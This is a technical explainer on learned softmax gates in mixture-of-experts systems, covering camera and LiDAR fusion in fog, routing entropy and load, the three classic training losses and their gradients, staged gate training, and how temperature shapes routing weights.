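# Learned gating over models and sensors, and the risk of routing collapse

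## What is a learned gate, and what does it decide?

A learned gate is a small neural network that sets, for each input, how much each of several other models contributes to a combined prediction. These models are called experts, and the gate and experts together are called a mixture of experts. The gate outputs one number, the gate weight, for each expert. Engineers use gates in robots and self-driving cars, where each expert typically handles one sensor, and in large language models, where the experts are blocks of the network itself.

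A car driving in fog carries a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. One network detects other vehicles in the camera image, and a second detects them in the LiDAR's measured points. Fog hurts the LiDAR expert much more than the camera expert, because the droplets scatter laser light back at the sensor. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, report that the LiDAR's range shrinks to about 25 metres when visibility is below 50 metres. They also drove 10,000 kilometres through northern Europe, trained detectors on the clear-weather recordings only, and scored them by average precision, a 0-to-100 measure that rewards finding the cars that are there and penalises false alarms. The LiDAR-only detector scored 57.3 in clear weather and 25.2 in dense fog, while the camera-only detector scored 75.8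 and 78.3. The camera-only detector's small rise probably reflects simpler scenes in the foggy recordings.

Using both sensors worked in clear weather, where two networks that merged camera, LiDAR and other sensor data in ordinary ways, without adjusting for conditions, scored 78.0 and 76.6. In dense fog they scored 68.5 and 69.2, nine or ten points worse than the camera alone. They had learned on clear days to rely on the LiDAR and kept doing so. A gate ought to prevent this by shifting weight to the camera in fog.

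### The weighted sum

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, wrote the combination as a weighted sum. In current notation:

y(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ(x) is that expert's gate weight. To get the weights, the gate first computes a raw score zᵢ(x) for each expert, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights:

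wᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring expert 2.7 times the weight of the other, a gap of 2 gives it 7.4 times, and a gap of 5 gives it 148 times. (Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax shrinks or stretches these gaps.)

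In an invented example on the foggy road, the camera expert gives a probability of 0.9 that there is a car ahead, and the LiDAR expert, affected by the fog, gives 0.2. Suppose the gate's logits are 2 for the camera and 0 for the LiDAR. Then exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so the camera's weight is 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 and the LiDAR's is 0.12. The combined probability is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.82. If the logits were equal, both weights would be 0.5 and the combined probability would be 0.55. A car that brakes at 0.6 or above would brake with the first weights but not with the second, even though the experts' outputs are the same.

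The gate can give the camera a high weight even when the camera is wrong, because its logits are only as good as its training and its input. That input can differ from what the experts receive. *AW-MoE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with seven experts, one for each kind of weather, that work on LiDAR and radar data, and a gate that classifies the weather from the camera image alone. This gate identified fog correctly 97.3% of the time and light snow 99.3% of the time, compared with 51.9% and 2.1% for a gate that used the point clouds. A gate that can't tell light snow from dry weather can't weight the experts for snow, however good those experts are.

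Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues gave the design its present form in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They trained several networks so that each learned to handle a subset of the training cases, and on a vowel-recognition task the procedure found subtasks that very simple experts could solve. In those early systems the mixture was the whole model, but in 2013 researchers moved gates into the layers of deep networks. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues scaled the idea up to layers with thousands of experts, only a handful of which run at a time, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Sensor gates also developed during the 2010s. Earlier pedestrian detectors had combined appearance, depth and motion experts with constant weights. Mees, Eitel and Burgard replaced the constants with a network that recomputed the weights from the experts' features in *Choosing Smartly* (2017).

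### Where the gate sits

In the foggy-road calculation, each expert makes a final prediction and the gate takes a weighted average of them. Mees and colleagues' system for detecting people from a mobile robot works this way, with one expert for colour images and one for depth images. In a dark indoor scene, the gate sensibly favoured the depth expert, giving it a weight of 0.62 and the colour expert 0.38. Outdoors, it shifted mostly to colour. These weights are easy to interpret because each one is that expert's share of the final score.

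Many sensor systems mix earlier, at the level of internal features, the arrays of numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. *MMSense* (2025), a model for wireless sensing, uses a softmax gate to weight the image, radar and LiDAR features before later layers process the mixture. A weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that a sensor contributes a tenth of the answer, because the later layers can amplify a faint signal or ignore a strong one. Bijelic and colleagues also scale features, but they use a separate multiplier between 0 and 1 for each sensor's features instead of a softmax, so the network can turn several sensors down at once. The multipliers depend on how much each sensor's reading varies within small patches. This network scored 81.5 in dense fog, higher than the camera alone and much higher than the two networks that merged sensors without adjustment.

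Gates also choose between whole language models. Such a router sends each query to one model from a set, usually to save money by keeping easy queries away from expensive models. It doesn't combine the models' outputs in a weighted sum, because there is no known useful way to average two pieces of text. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, has a router in public beta. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, and none beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost.

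Inside a language model, gates choose experts far more often. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a gate in each mixture layer picks experts separately for each token, so the combination can differ at each position in the text, as in Shazeer and colleagues' layer. These experts are blocks of the network that don't produce finished answers, so nobody can check whether one of them was right about a given sentence. A handful of experts weighted once per input, such as a camera and a LiDAR, is easier to study because it makes sense to ask whether each one was right.

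### Soft or hard, sample-wise or fixed

Soft routing runs every expert and mixes the outputs by weight. Hard routing runs only the expert with the highest weight, or the top few. If three experts have logits 2, 1 and 0, soft routing gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To keep only the top two, Shazeer and colleagues' method sets the remaining logit to minus infinity before the softmax. The weights become 0.73, 0.27 and exactly 0, so the third expert doesn't have to run.

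Hard routing is attractive mainly because it saves computation. Shazeer and colleagues trained a series of language models that each ran 4 experts per position, while the total number available grew from 4 to 4,096 and computation stayed roughly constant. The model with 4 experts did about as well as an ordinary network using the same computation, and the largest had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. With only a camera and a LiDAR, hard routing saves much less and loses the partial correction that a second expert provides. When Mees and colleagues switched to whichever expert their gate preferred, average precision was 71.0, against 80.4 for the soft mixture. The size of that gap is uncertain because the test used one sequence of 1,066 frames, but hard switching did no better there than the depth expert alone (71.6).

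Hard routing can still work well in a car. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave their detector three experts, one using the camera, one using the LiDAR and one using both, and a gate that sends each candidate object to just one of them. When they removed the LiDAR data entirely, the gate sent 92% of candidates to the camera expert. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the combined expert and only 1% to the camera expert, compared with 6% to the camera expert in clear conditions. This is probably because they trained the gate to pick the combined expert whenever both sensors were present, as they still are in fog. The detector scored 67.9 in fog, slightly ahead of the best rival they compared (66.3), so the combined expert evidently still worked well.

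Soft and hard weights can each be either sample-wise or fixed. Sample-wise weighting computes the weights afresh for each input. Fixed weighting applies the same weights to every input, either equal ones or ones that an engineer tuned once. For example, always using the camera and ignoring the LiDAR is hard routing with fixed weights, and it works poorly at night. Equal fixed weights scored 71.1 in Mees and colleagues' test, so on that sequence the gain required weights that were both soft and varied with the input.

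### Routing entropy and load

Two measurements describe how a gate spreads its weight. Routing entropy concerns a single input and is defined as

H(x) = −Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · ln wᵢ(x)

The entropy of the gate's weights is zero when one expert gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K experts share it equally. For the foggy frame above, with weights 0.88 and 0.12, the entropy is 0.37, compared with 0.69 (ln 2) for two equal weights.

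An expert's load is the share of all inputs, or of the total weight, that it receives across a batch or dataset. If a hard gate sends three frames out of ten to the camera expert, the camera's load is 30%. Shazeer and colleagues distinguish summed weight, which they call "importance", from the number of examples, which they call "load", because one expert may receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small ones.

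It is tempting to take low routing entropy as a sign that one expert dominates. Suppose a test drive has 50 clear frames and 50 foggy ones, and compare three gates:

| Camera's weight, clear frames | Camera's weight, foggy frames | Average routing entropy | Camera's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |

The gates in the top two rows have the same entropy on every frame, but one divides the work cleanly by weather and the other uses the camera for everything. The second pattern could be routing collapse, in which a gate sends nearly all the weight to one or a few experts although others would help on some inputs. It could also be justified concentration, if the camera is the better expert on all 100 frames. Neither measurement can distinguish the two, because neither involves the accuracy of the experts.

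The reverse implication does hold when load is measured by weight. If one expert takes 99% of the total weight over a dataset, its weight must be high, and the routing entropy low, on most single inputs. The implication does not hold when load is measured by the number of inputs each expert handles. If a gate over two sensors gives the camera a weight of 0.51 on every frame and only the top expert runs, the camera handles 100% of the frames even though the routing entropy is almost at its maximum.

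Published papers don't use the terms consistently. In *MoRE* (2026), "routing entropy" means the entropy of the experts' shares of tokens over the full training set, which measures how even the load is. *Self-Routing* (2026) reports the same quantity under the heading of expert utilisation, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even use, and gives 0.617 for an ordinary learned router over 4.43 million tokens. In *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026), "local entropy" is per-token entropy, averaged over a batch. A low value in the first two papers means that a few experts process most of the tokens, whereas in the third it means only that the gate puts most of its weight on a few experts for each token.

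Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, saw the difference while training a single model on images and text. They added a training term that lowered the entropy of each text token's weights. Routing became sharp, but every text token went to the same expert, which had a fixed capacity and dropped most of them. They also found that measuring load over all tokens together can miss this failure. Their data held between 3 and 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens, so a gate could come within 0.5% of the best possible score for even weight by spreading the image tokens perfectly while dropping all the text.

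Fog plays the same role in driving as text did in that dataset, but it is much rarer. Bijelic and colleagues cite a figure of 0.01% for how often thick fog occurs in typical North American driving. If a gate gave the blinded LiDAR full weight in every one of those frames, the LiDAR's load over a year of driving would change by at most one part in ten thousand.

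## How does a softmax gate learn which expert to favour?

Most gates learn which expert to favour without being told which one is better. Engineers collect training examples with known correct answers and choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the system was on an example. For every adjustable number in the gate and the experts, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. It then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. If the gradient on the camera's logit is negative, the step raises that logit, and the camera gets more weight on similar inputs.

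The gradients depend on the loss. Jacobs and colleagues set out three losses in 1991, and all three are still in use.

### Three losses

Let t be the target, meaning the correct answer, and let y = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ be the combined output. When the output is a single number, the losses are:

Blended loss: E = (t − y)²

Separate-error loss: E = Σᵢ wᵢ (t − fᵢ)²

Mixture loss: E = −ln Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−½(t − fᵢ)²)

The blended loss is the squared error of the combined prediction. The separate-error loss compares each expert's prediction with the target, then averages the errors using the gate weights. This average is the expected error if the gate picked one expert at random, with the gate weights as probabilities.

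The mixture loss starts from the same random pick. It models the target as a draw from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on the chosen expert's output. The exponential is proportional to the probability of the target under expert i's curve, so the sum is proportional to the total probability of the target. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. An expert that is far off adds almost nothing to the sum, so it raises the loss only slightly as long as another expert with a reasonable weight is close.

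### From the loss to the logits

One property of softmax gives the gradient on a logit in all three cases. Raising expert i's logit increases its weight and takes weight from the others in proportion to what they hold. Suppose each expert has some number aᵢ that the gate can't change, and let ā = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ be the weighted average. Then

∂ā/∂zᵢ = wᵢ (aᵢ − ā)

Raising expert i's logit pulls the weighted average towards that expert's output, more strongly when the expert already has a lot of weight.

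In the separate-error loss, the number is the expert's squared error eᵢ = (t − fᵢ)², and the average is the loss itself. The gradient is

∂E/∂zᵢ = wᵢ (eᵢ − E)

An expert gains weight if its error is below the weighted average and loses weight if its error is above it.

In the blended loss, the number is the expert's output and the average is y. The chain rule gives

∂E/∂zᵢ = −2 (t − y) · wᵢ (fᵢ − y)

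If the combined output is too low, the blended loss raises the logit of every expert whose output is above the combined output, even one that is far too high. Suppose the target is 1 and three equally weighted experts output 0.9, 3 and −1.5, so the combined output is 0.8. The gradient is −0.29 on the logit of the expert that output 3 and −0.01 on the logit of the nearly correct expert. The blended loss raises the worse expert's logit about twenty times as much because shifting weight to that expert raises the combined output fastest. The separate-error loss would lower that expert's logit and raise the nearly correct one's.

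In the mixture loss, the number is gᵢ = exp(−½eᵢ), the average is G = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ, and the loss is −ln G. Its gradient is

∂E/∂zᵢ = −wᵢ (gᵢ − G) / G = wᵢ − hᵢ, where hᵢ = wᵢgᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ

The gate weight wᵢ is the probability that the gate assigns to expert i before the target is known, and the posterior responsibility hᵢ is that probability updated using the target. As Jacobs and Jordan point out, training moves wᵢ towards hᵢ. If an expert predicted the target better than the others, its responsibility exceeds its weight, and the training step raises its logit.

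Computing a responsibility requires the target, so responsibilities are available only during training. The gate computes its weights from the input alone, so it can at best learn the average responsibility over inputs it can't distinguish. If the camera's responsibility is 0.9 on half of the foggy frames and 0.5 on the other half, and the gate can't distinguish the two halves, its weight for the camera settles near 0.7.

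A classifier trained to predict the labels hᵢ has the same gradient, wᵢ − hᵢ. The mixture loss therefore trains the gate as a classifier whose classes are the experts and whose labels are fractions instead of a single right answer. Some systems do this explicitly. *Mixture-of-Experts Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reliability-Constrained Energy-Efficient PDCCH Monitoring* (2026), which predicts when a network will send a grant to a connected device, computes the responsibilities and then trains its gate on them with the standard classification loss.

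### One example under all three losses

Suppose the target is 1, expert A gives 0.9, expert B gives −0.2, and each has a weight of 0.5. The combined output is 0.35. The separate squared errors are 0.01 for A and 1.44 for B, so g is 0.995 for A and 0.487 for B. The equal weights cancel, so dividing each g by the sum of the two gives responsibilities of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

| | Blended loss | Separate-error loss | Mixture loss |
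|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the loss | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gradient on A's logit | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Gradient on B's logit | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradient on A's output | −0.65 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gradient on B's output | −0.65 | −1.20 | −0.39 |

All three losses move weight from B to A, and by similar amounts once they are scaled alike. The mixture loss has a factor of ½ that the other two lack, and halving their gradients would give −0.18, close to the mixture loss's −0.17.

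The blended and separate-error losses give the same logit gradients here only because there are two experts with equal weights. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) builds on an older identity, in which the blended loss equals the separate-error loss minus the spread of the outputs, Σᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)². In the example, 0.4225 = 0.725 − 0.3025. With two experts, the spread is greatest at equal weights, where its gradient is zero, so the two losses have the same gradients. If A's weight were already 0.8, the gradients on its logit would be −0.11 under the blended loss and −0.23 under the separate-error loss.

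The responsibilities also depend on the variance of the bell curves, which the engineer usually sets. With a variance σ², the exponent becomes −eᵢ/(2σ²). Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used σ = 0.25. In the example, that value would reduce B's responsibility from 0.33 to about 0.00001 and push the gate towards A almost as strongly as possible. A small variance can therefore give one expert nearly all the responsibility even when it is only modestly more accurate. Jacobs and Jordan gave each expert its own σ.

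### Why the blended loss does not make experts specialise

The losses differ much more in how they train the experts. The gradients on expert i's output are:

Blended loss: −2wᵢ (t − y)

Separate-error loss: −2wᵢ (t − fᵢ)

Mixture loss: −hᵢ (t − fᵢ)

An expert's weight or responsibility scales the gradient it receives from each example. An expert with a weight of 0.01 learns from an example at a hundredth of the strength it would have at full weight, and this scaling can set up the feedback loop behind routing collapse.

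Under the blended loss, the remaining factor is the error of the combined output, which is the same for every expert. In the example, A is nearly right and B is badly wrong, yet both have a gradient of −0.65 and both outputs rise at the same rate. If the weights stayed at 0.5, training on this one case would stop when A reached 1.55 and B reached 0.45, because their average would equal the target of 1. A would then be further from the target than when it started. Hinton's lecture *Mixtures of Experts* shows a clearer case, in which an expert's output lies on one side of the target and the average of the others lies on the opposite side. Training then moves that expert away from the target from the first step.

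Jacobs and colleagues objected to the blended loss because each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes what all the others must learn. They argued that this coupling makes the experts cooperate and tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case. Under the separate-error loss, each expert has to produce the whole answer, and changes in the other experts can affect the size of its gradient through the gate but never its direction.

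They preferred the mixture loss to the separate-error loss because it makes the better expert learn faster early in training. Suppose two equally weighted experts are 2 and 3 away from the target. The separate-error loss gives them gradients of size 2 and 3, so the worse expert learns faster. The mixture loss gives 1.85 and 0.23, so the better expert learns eight times as fast. With equal weights, the better expert is sure to learn faster when every expert is more than 1 away from the target, which is the condition they gave. When an expert is closer, the order can reverse. In the table above, A is already so close that B gets the larger gradient under both losses, by about 6 to 1 under the mixture loss and 12 to 1 under the separate-error loss.

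The 1991 experiments show that training with the mixture loss can divide a task among experts. On a four-vowel problem with 75 speakers, the experts started with equal weights and at first all drifted towards the same compromise boundary. Small differences between them then grew, and different experts took over different pairs of vowels. Whether a mixture had four or eight experts, all but two or three ended every run with a weight of effectively zero. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as single networks (1,124 against 2,209 for the smaller models) and reached the same test accuracy, 90%. But the experiments did not include a mixture trained on the blended loss, so the paper's case against that loss is based on the gradients.

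Jeffares and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though for ensembles that average their members with fixed weights and have no gate. When they trained five copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the loss of the averaged prediction, the ensemble reached 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.1% when they trained the copies separately and averaged their predictions afterwards. On four regression datasets, members shifted their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancelled, as in the pattern of 1.55 and 0.45. Removing each member's constant shift typically eliminated about half of the apparent disagreement. Dropping some members at test time raised the error sharply, because the remaining shifts no longer cancelled. A gate lets experts benefit from specialising in a way that fixed weights don't, so a gated system might lose less accuracy.

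For classifiers, the blended and mixture losses are the same if the system averages its experts' probabilities. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gives to the right answer. With averaging, this is −ln Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability expert i gives to the right answer, which is the mixture loss with qᵢ in place of gᵢ. On the foggy road from the previous section, the camera expert put the probability of a car at 0.9 and the LiDAR expert at 0.2, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If there is a car, the camera's responsibility is 0.97 and the gradient on its logit is −0.09, which raises its weight slightly. If the road is empty, its responsibility is only 0.48, and the gradient of +0.40 pushes its weight down much more strongly.

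Some systems average the experts' raw class scores before turning them into probabilities, which gives another form of blended loss. *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) analyses this case and warns that experts may specialise more slowly, because an expert that helps the system reach a correct answer gets only a small gradient.

Engineers still often use the blended loss. For example, *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) trains its gate on the error of the combined prediction. A gate that mixes internal features has little alternative, because features are not predictions and have no error of their own. In *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification*, Jithin S., Anvin Mariya P. B. and colleagues (2026) considered all three losses from 1991. They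 chose the separate-error loss for three experts with the same design, citing its stability, and the mixture loss for three experts with different designs. Their best detector used neither of these losses. It had a separate gate for each task, mixed the experts' features and learned from the final classification error. Its architecture also differed from the others, so the result doesn't settle which loss is better.

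### Training the experts and the gate together

In joint training, the gate and the experts start from scratch and learn together from the same loss. Jacobs and colleagues trained their system this way, and the advantage is that the experts can become different from one another. Jacobs and Jordan gave a gate three experts of different sizes and two tasks, identifying an object and locating it. The smallest expert had no hidden layer, but the locating task was simple enough not to need one. In every run, this expert took over locating objects and a larger one learned to identify them.

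*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses expectation-maximisation, an alternative to gradient descent that alternates between two steps. The first step computes the responsibilities with the current gate and experts. The second refits each expert, weighting each training case by the expert's responsibility for it, and adjusts the gate to shrink the differences hᵢ − wᵢ. Because the experts need only weighted training cases, not gradients, some of them can be decision trees.

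Joint training can settle on a poor division of the work. In *Learning in Gated Neural Networks*, Makkuva, Kannan and colleagues (2019) generated artificial data from a known gate and three known experts and tried to recover them. Both gradient descent on the blended loss and expectation-maximisation, which optimises the same likelihood as the mixture loss, got stuck on wrong solutions. They did much better by first fitting the experts with a specially designed loss, then training the gate on the mixture loss while keeping the experts fixed. The data suited this method because exactly one expert produced each answer, which is rarely true of cameras and LiDARs.

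A preliminary stage also helped *MME* (2026), a classifier for three-dimensional shapes. Before joint training, its gate learned which regions of a shape mattered to each expert. Accuracy was 86.1% with this stage and 83.4% without it. During joint training, each expert got better at the classes the gate assigned to it and worse at the others, as the scaled gradients would produce. If one expert fails, the others are therefore worse substitutes than they were before joint training.

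### Training the gate on finished experts

The gate can also learn after the experts have been trained and their parameters frozen. Statisticians use a version of this method called stacking, which Wolpert introduced in *Stacked Generalization* (1992). In its basic form, stacking leaves one example out of the training data, trains each model on the rest, and records each model's prediction for the missing example along with the correct answer. It repeats this for every example, then trains a second-level model on these records to combine the predictions.

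The held-out predictions matter because a model can be more accurate on examples it was trained on than on new ones. Suppose a LiDAR expert has partly memorised its training drives and is right 99% of the time on them but only 80% of the time on new roads, while the camera expert is right 90% of the time on both. A gate trained on the original drives would learn to favour the LiDAR expert, while a gate trained on held-out drives would learn to favour the camera expert.

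Wolpert's scheme left the form of the combiner open. In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) used softmax weights that vary with the input, which makes the combiner a gate. They first fit each model and estimate the probability it would have given each data point if that point had been left out of the fit. They then choose the weights that minimise −Σₙ ln Σᵢ wᵢ(xₙ)pᵢₙ, where pᵢₙ is that probability for model i and data point n. This is the mixture loss with frozen experts. They also add a prior that pulls the weights for different kinds of input towards a shared average, because a gate can otherwise learn extreme weights from a few cases. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method to models that estimate the masses and radii of stars.

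Freezing the experts also removes the main objection to the blended loss, since no expert can drift away from the target to compensate for another. The gate can then exploit errors that cancel. If two frozen experts reliably give 0.9 and 1.2 when the answer is 1, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make the combined output exactly right. The separate-error loss would put all the weight on the expert that gives 0.9, because for any given input that loss is lowest when the expert with the smallest expected error gets all the weight. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (Gong, He and Zhang, 2026) uses a blended loss to train a softmax gate over generative models that are already trained. The loss measures the distance between the true distribution of answers and the weighted blend of the models' distributions, and it needs only samples from each model.

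When the gate is trained separately, the experts can't adapt to one another. If they all make the same mistakes, reweighting them can't correct those mistakes. But an expert that gets almost no weight loses none of its ability, so it can still serve as a fallback expert that gives a usable prediction when the dominant expert fails. Some sensor-fusion detectors are also trained in stages.

### Telling the gate which expert to use

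In the remaining arrangement, each training example has a label naming the right expert, and the gate is trained as an ordinary classifier. The gradient on its logits is wᵢ − 1 for the named expert and wᵢ for every other. In the worked example, a label naming A would give A's logit a gradient of −0.5, compared with −0.17 under the mixture loss. The label does not show how much better A was, so it would be the same if B had given 0.89 instead of −0.2.

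The labels can come from people, from the recording conditions or from an earlier stage of training. According to Jacobs and colleagues, an earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel avoided the coupling problem because its designers decided in advance which subtask each expert would learn. *A model for learning to segment temporal sequences* (2007) computes the labels itself. It first trains the experts without a gate, while estimating the best weights for each moment as free parameters. It then trains a gate to predict those weights from the gate's input. Makkuva and colleagues point out that if the experts are known exactly and the data has no noise, each answer can be traced to the expert that produced it, so training the gate reduces to classification.

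With real sensors, the label often names a condition, such as the weather or which sensors are working, because that is easier to record than which expert was most accurate. A gate trained on weather labels can reach a loss of almost zero by sending every snowy frame to the snow expert, even if another expert detects more cars in snow.

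## What does the temperature change?

The temperature T is a positive number that divides the logits before the softmax:

wᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)/T)

The ordinary softmax has T = 1. The ratio between two experts' weights is now exp(gap/T), so a low temperature sharpens the weights and a high one evens them out. For three experts with logits 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | Weights | Routing entropy (maximum 1.10) |
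|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 1.09 |

The temperature never changes how the gate ranks the experts. A gate that runs only its top expert therefore picks the same one for a given input at every temperature, unless it also adds noise.

### From soft to hard routing

Let Δ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. All the non-winning experts together get at most (K − 1) · exp(−Δ/T) of the weight. To prove it, call the winner expert 1. For any other expert j,

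wⱼ = w₁ · exp(−(z₁ − zⱼ)/T) ≤ exp(−Δ/T), because w₁ ≤ 1 and z₁ − zⱼ ≥ Δ.

Summing over the K − 1 non-winning experts gives the bound. In the example, K = 3 and Δ = 1. At T = 0.5 the bound is 0.27 and the true total is 0.13. At T = 1 the bound is 0.74 and the true total is 0.33. At T = 5 the bound is 1.64, which is useless because the weights can't total more than 1. At T = 0.1 the bound is 0.00009, so the soft gate is effectively hard.

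As T approaches zero, soft routing becomes hard routing for any input where a single expert has the highest logit. If two experts tie for the highest logit, their weights stay equal at every temperature. Close to a tie, the gate still mixes the experts' outputs. With two experts, both keep at least 5% of the weight whenever their logits differ by less than about 2.9T.

Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, shows that the share of inputs in this band determines how far the squared error of the soft system can differ from that of the hard one. If the share of inputs with a gap below t shrinks at least as fast as t^α, the difference in error shrinks at least as fast as T^α, provided the targets and the experts' outputs are bounded. A low temperature alone does not guarantee a small difference. Suppose a camera-and-LiDAR gate has logits within 0.29 of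 each other on 30% of frames. Even at T = 0.1 it blends the two sensors on those frames, so training it with soft routing and deploying it with hard routing would change the output on all of them.

### What happens to the gradients

The temperature also appears in the gradients. The chain rule adds a factor of 1/T to the softmax identity from the last section, giving

∂ā/∂zᵢ = wᵢ (aᵢ − ā) / T

and the mixture-loss gradient on a logit becomes (wᵢ − hᵢ)/T. The weights on the right-hand side depend on T as well, so the total effect isn't simply a division. With two experts, the weight of one changes by w(1 − w)/T for each small unit of change in its logit:

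| Gap between the logits | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.039 |

At a low temperature, the gate responds strongly while the experts are nearly tied but hardly at all once a gap has opened, whereas at a higher temperature it responds more weakly but keeps responding as the gap grows. Suppose a gate has learned on clear roads to favour the LiDAR by a logit gap of 5, and the LiDAR is then wrong on a foggy training frame. Under the separate-error loss, the gradient on the logits is more than 400 times larger at T = 5 than at T = 0.5. The problem is smaller under the mixture loss, because the responsibility hᵢ of a badly wrong expert can fall to near 0 even when its weight wᵢ is near 1, which makes the difference wᵢ − hᵢ large.

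Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) point out in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that, under the blended loss, the softmax factor slows a suppressed expert's recovery twice. It shrinks the gradient that reaches the expert's logit, and then shrinks the effect of the logit's change on the expert's weight. With two experts and a steady signal in favour of the suppressed one, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting weight, so an expert at 0.001 needs about ten times as long as one at 0.01. Raising the temperature speeds recovery by increasing the starting weight. If the two logits differ by 5, the expert with the lower logit has a weight of 0.007 at T = 1 and 0.27 at T = 5.

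The experts' own training changes too, since the gate weight scales the gradient each expert receives. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the third expert learns about 17 times as strongly at T = 5 as at T = 0.5 under the blended or separate-error loss. This is the usual argument for a warm gate early in training, when the gate's preferences are mostly accidents of initialisation. (When the gate and experts train together, there is also a critical temperature below which an even split between them becomes unstable.)

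### How a gate outgrows a fixed temperature

Most gates end in a linear layer, z = Vh + b, where h is a set of internal features. Setting T = 5 divides the logits z by 5, so if training multiplies V and b by 5, the gate gives exactly the weights that the original gave at T = 1. A fixed temperature therefore doesn't limit which functions such a gate can represent, but it affects the gate's initial weights and how fast they change during training.

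At temperature T, plain gradient descent needs about T² times as many steps as at T = 1, because the logits must grow T times as large to produce the same weights and each gradient on them is T times smaller. At T = 30, that is about 900 times as many steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the typical size of the gradient, reduce the factor to roughly T.

Whether the logits do keep growing depends mainly on the loss. If the gate is trained with the separate-error loss and one frozen expert is the best on some type of input, raising that expert's logit always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) argues similarly that, under the mixture loss in language models, the gradient raises an expert's logit once that expert has even a weak advantage on a token.

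Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simpler system in which a softmax mixes a set of trainable vectors to match one fixed target. With the logistic loss, which classifiers use, the weights converge to 1 for one vector and 0 for the rest, although an even mixture could fit equally well. With the squared loss, they generally stop partway because the error and the gradient shrink quickly as the output reaches the target. They attribute the polarization to training the scores and the vectors together. Their model has no inputs, and they were writing about attention in language models, so the result is only suggestive for gates.

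If the logits are bounded, the gate can't offset the temperature by making them larger. A cosine gate bounds them by scoring each expert with the cosine of the angle between the input's features and a learned vector for that expert. Every score lies between −1 and 1, so no two scores can differ by more than 2. With three experts, the largest possible weight is 0.96 at T = 0.5, 0.79 at T = 1 and 0.43 at T = 5.

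Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, sets a softer limit. Producing the same gate at temperature T requires a V that is T times as large, which multiplies the penalty by T². A temperature of 5 with a given decay on V is therefore equivalent to a temperature of 1 with 25 times the decay. The limit weakens if the earlier layers can enlarge the features h instead, so it works best when those layers have the same penalty or the network normalises the features.

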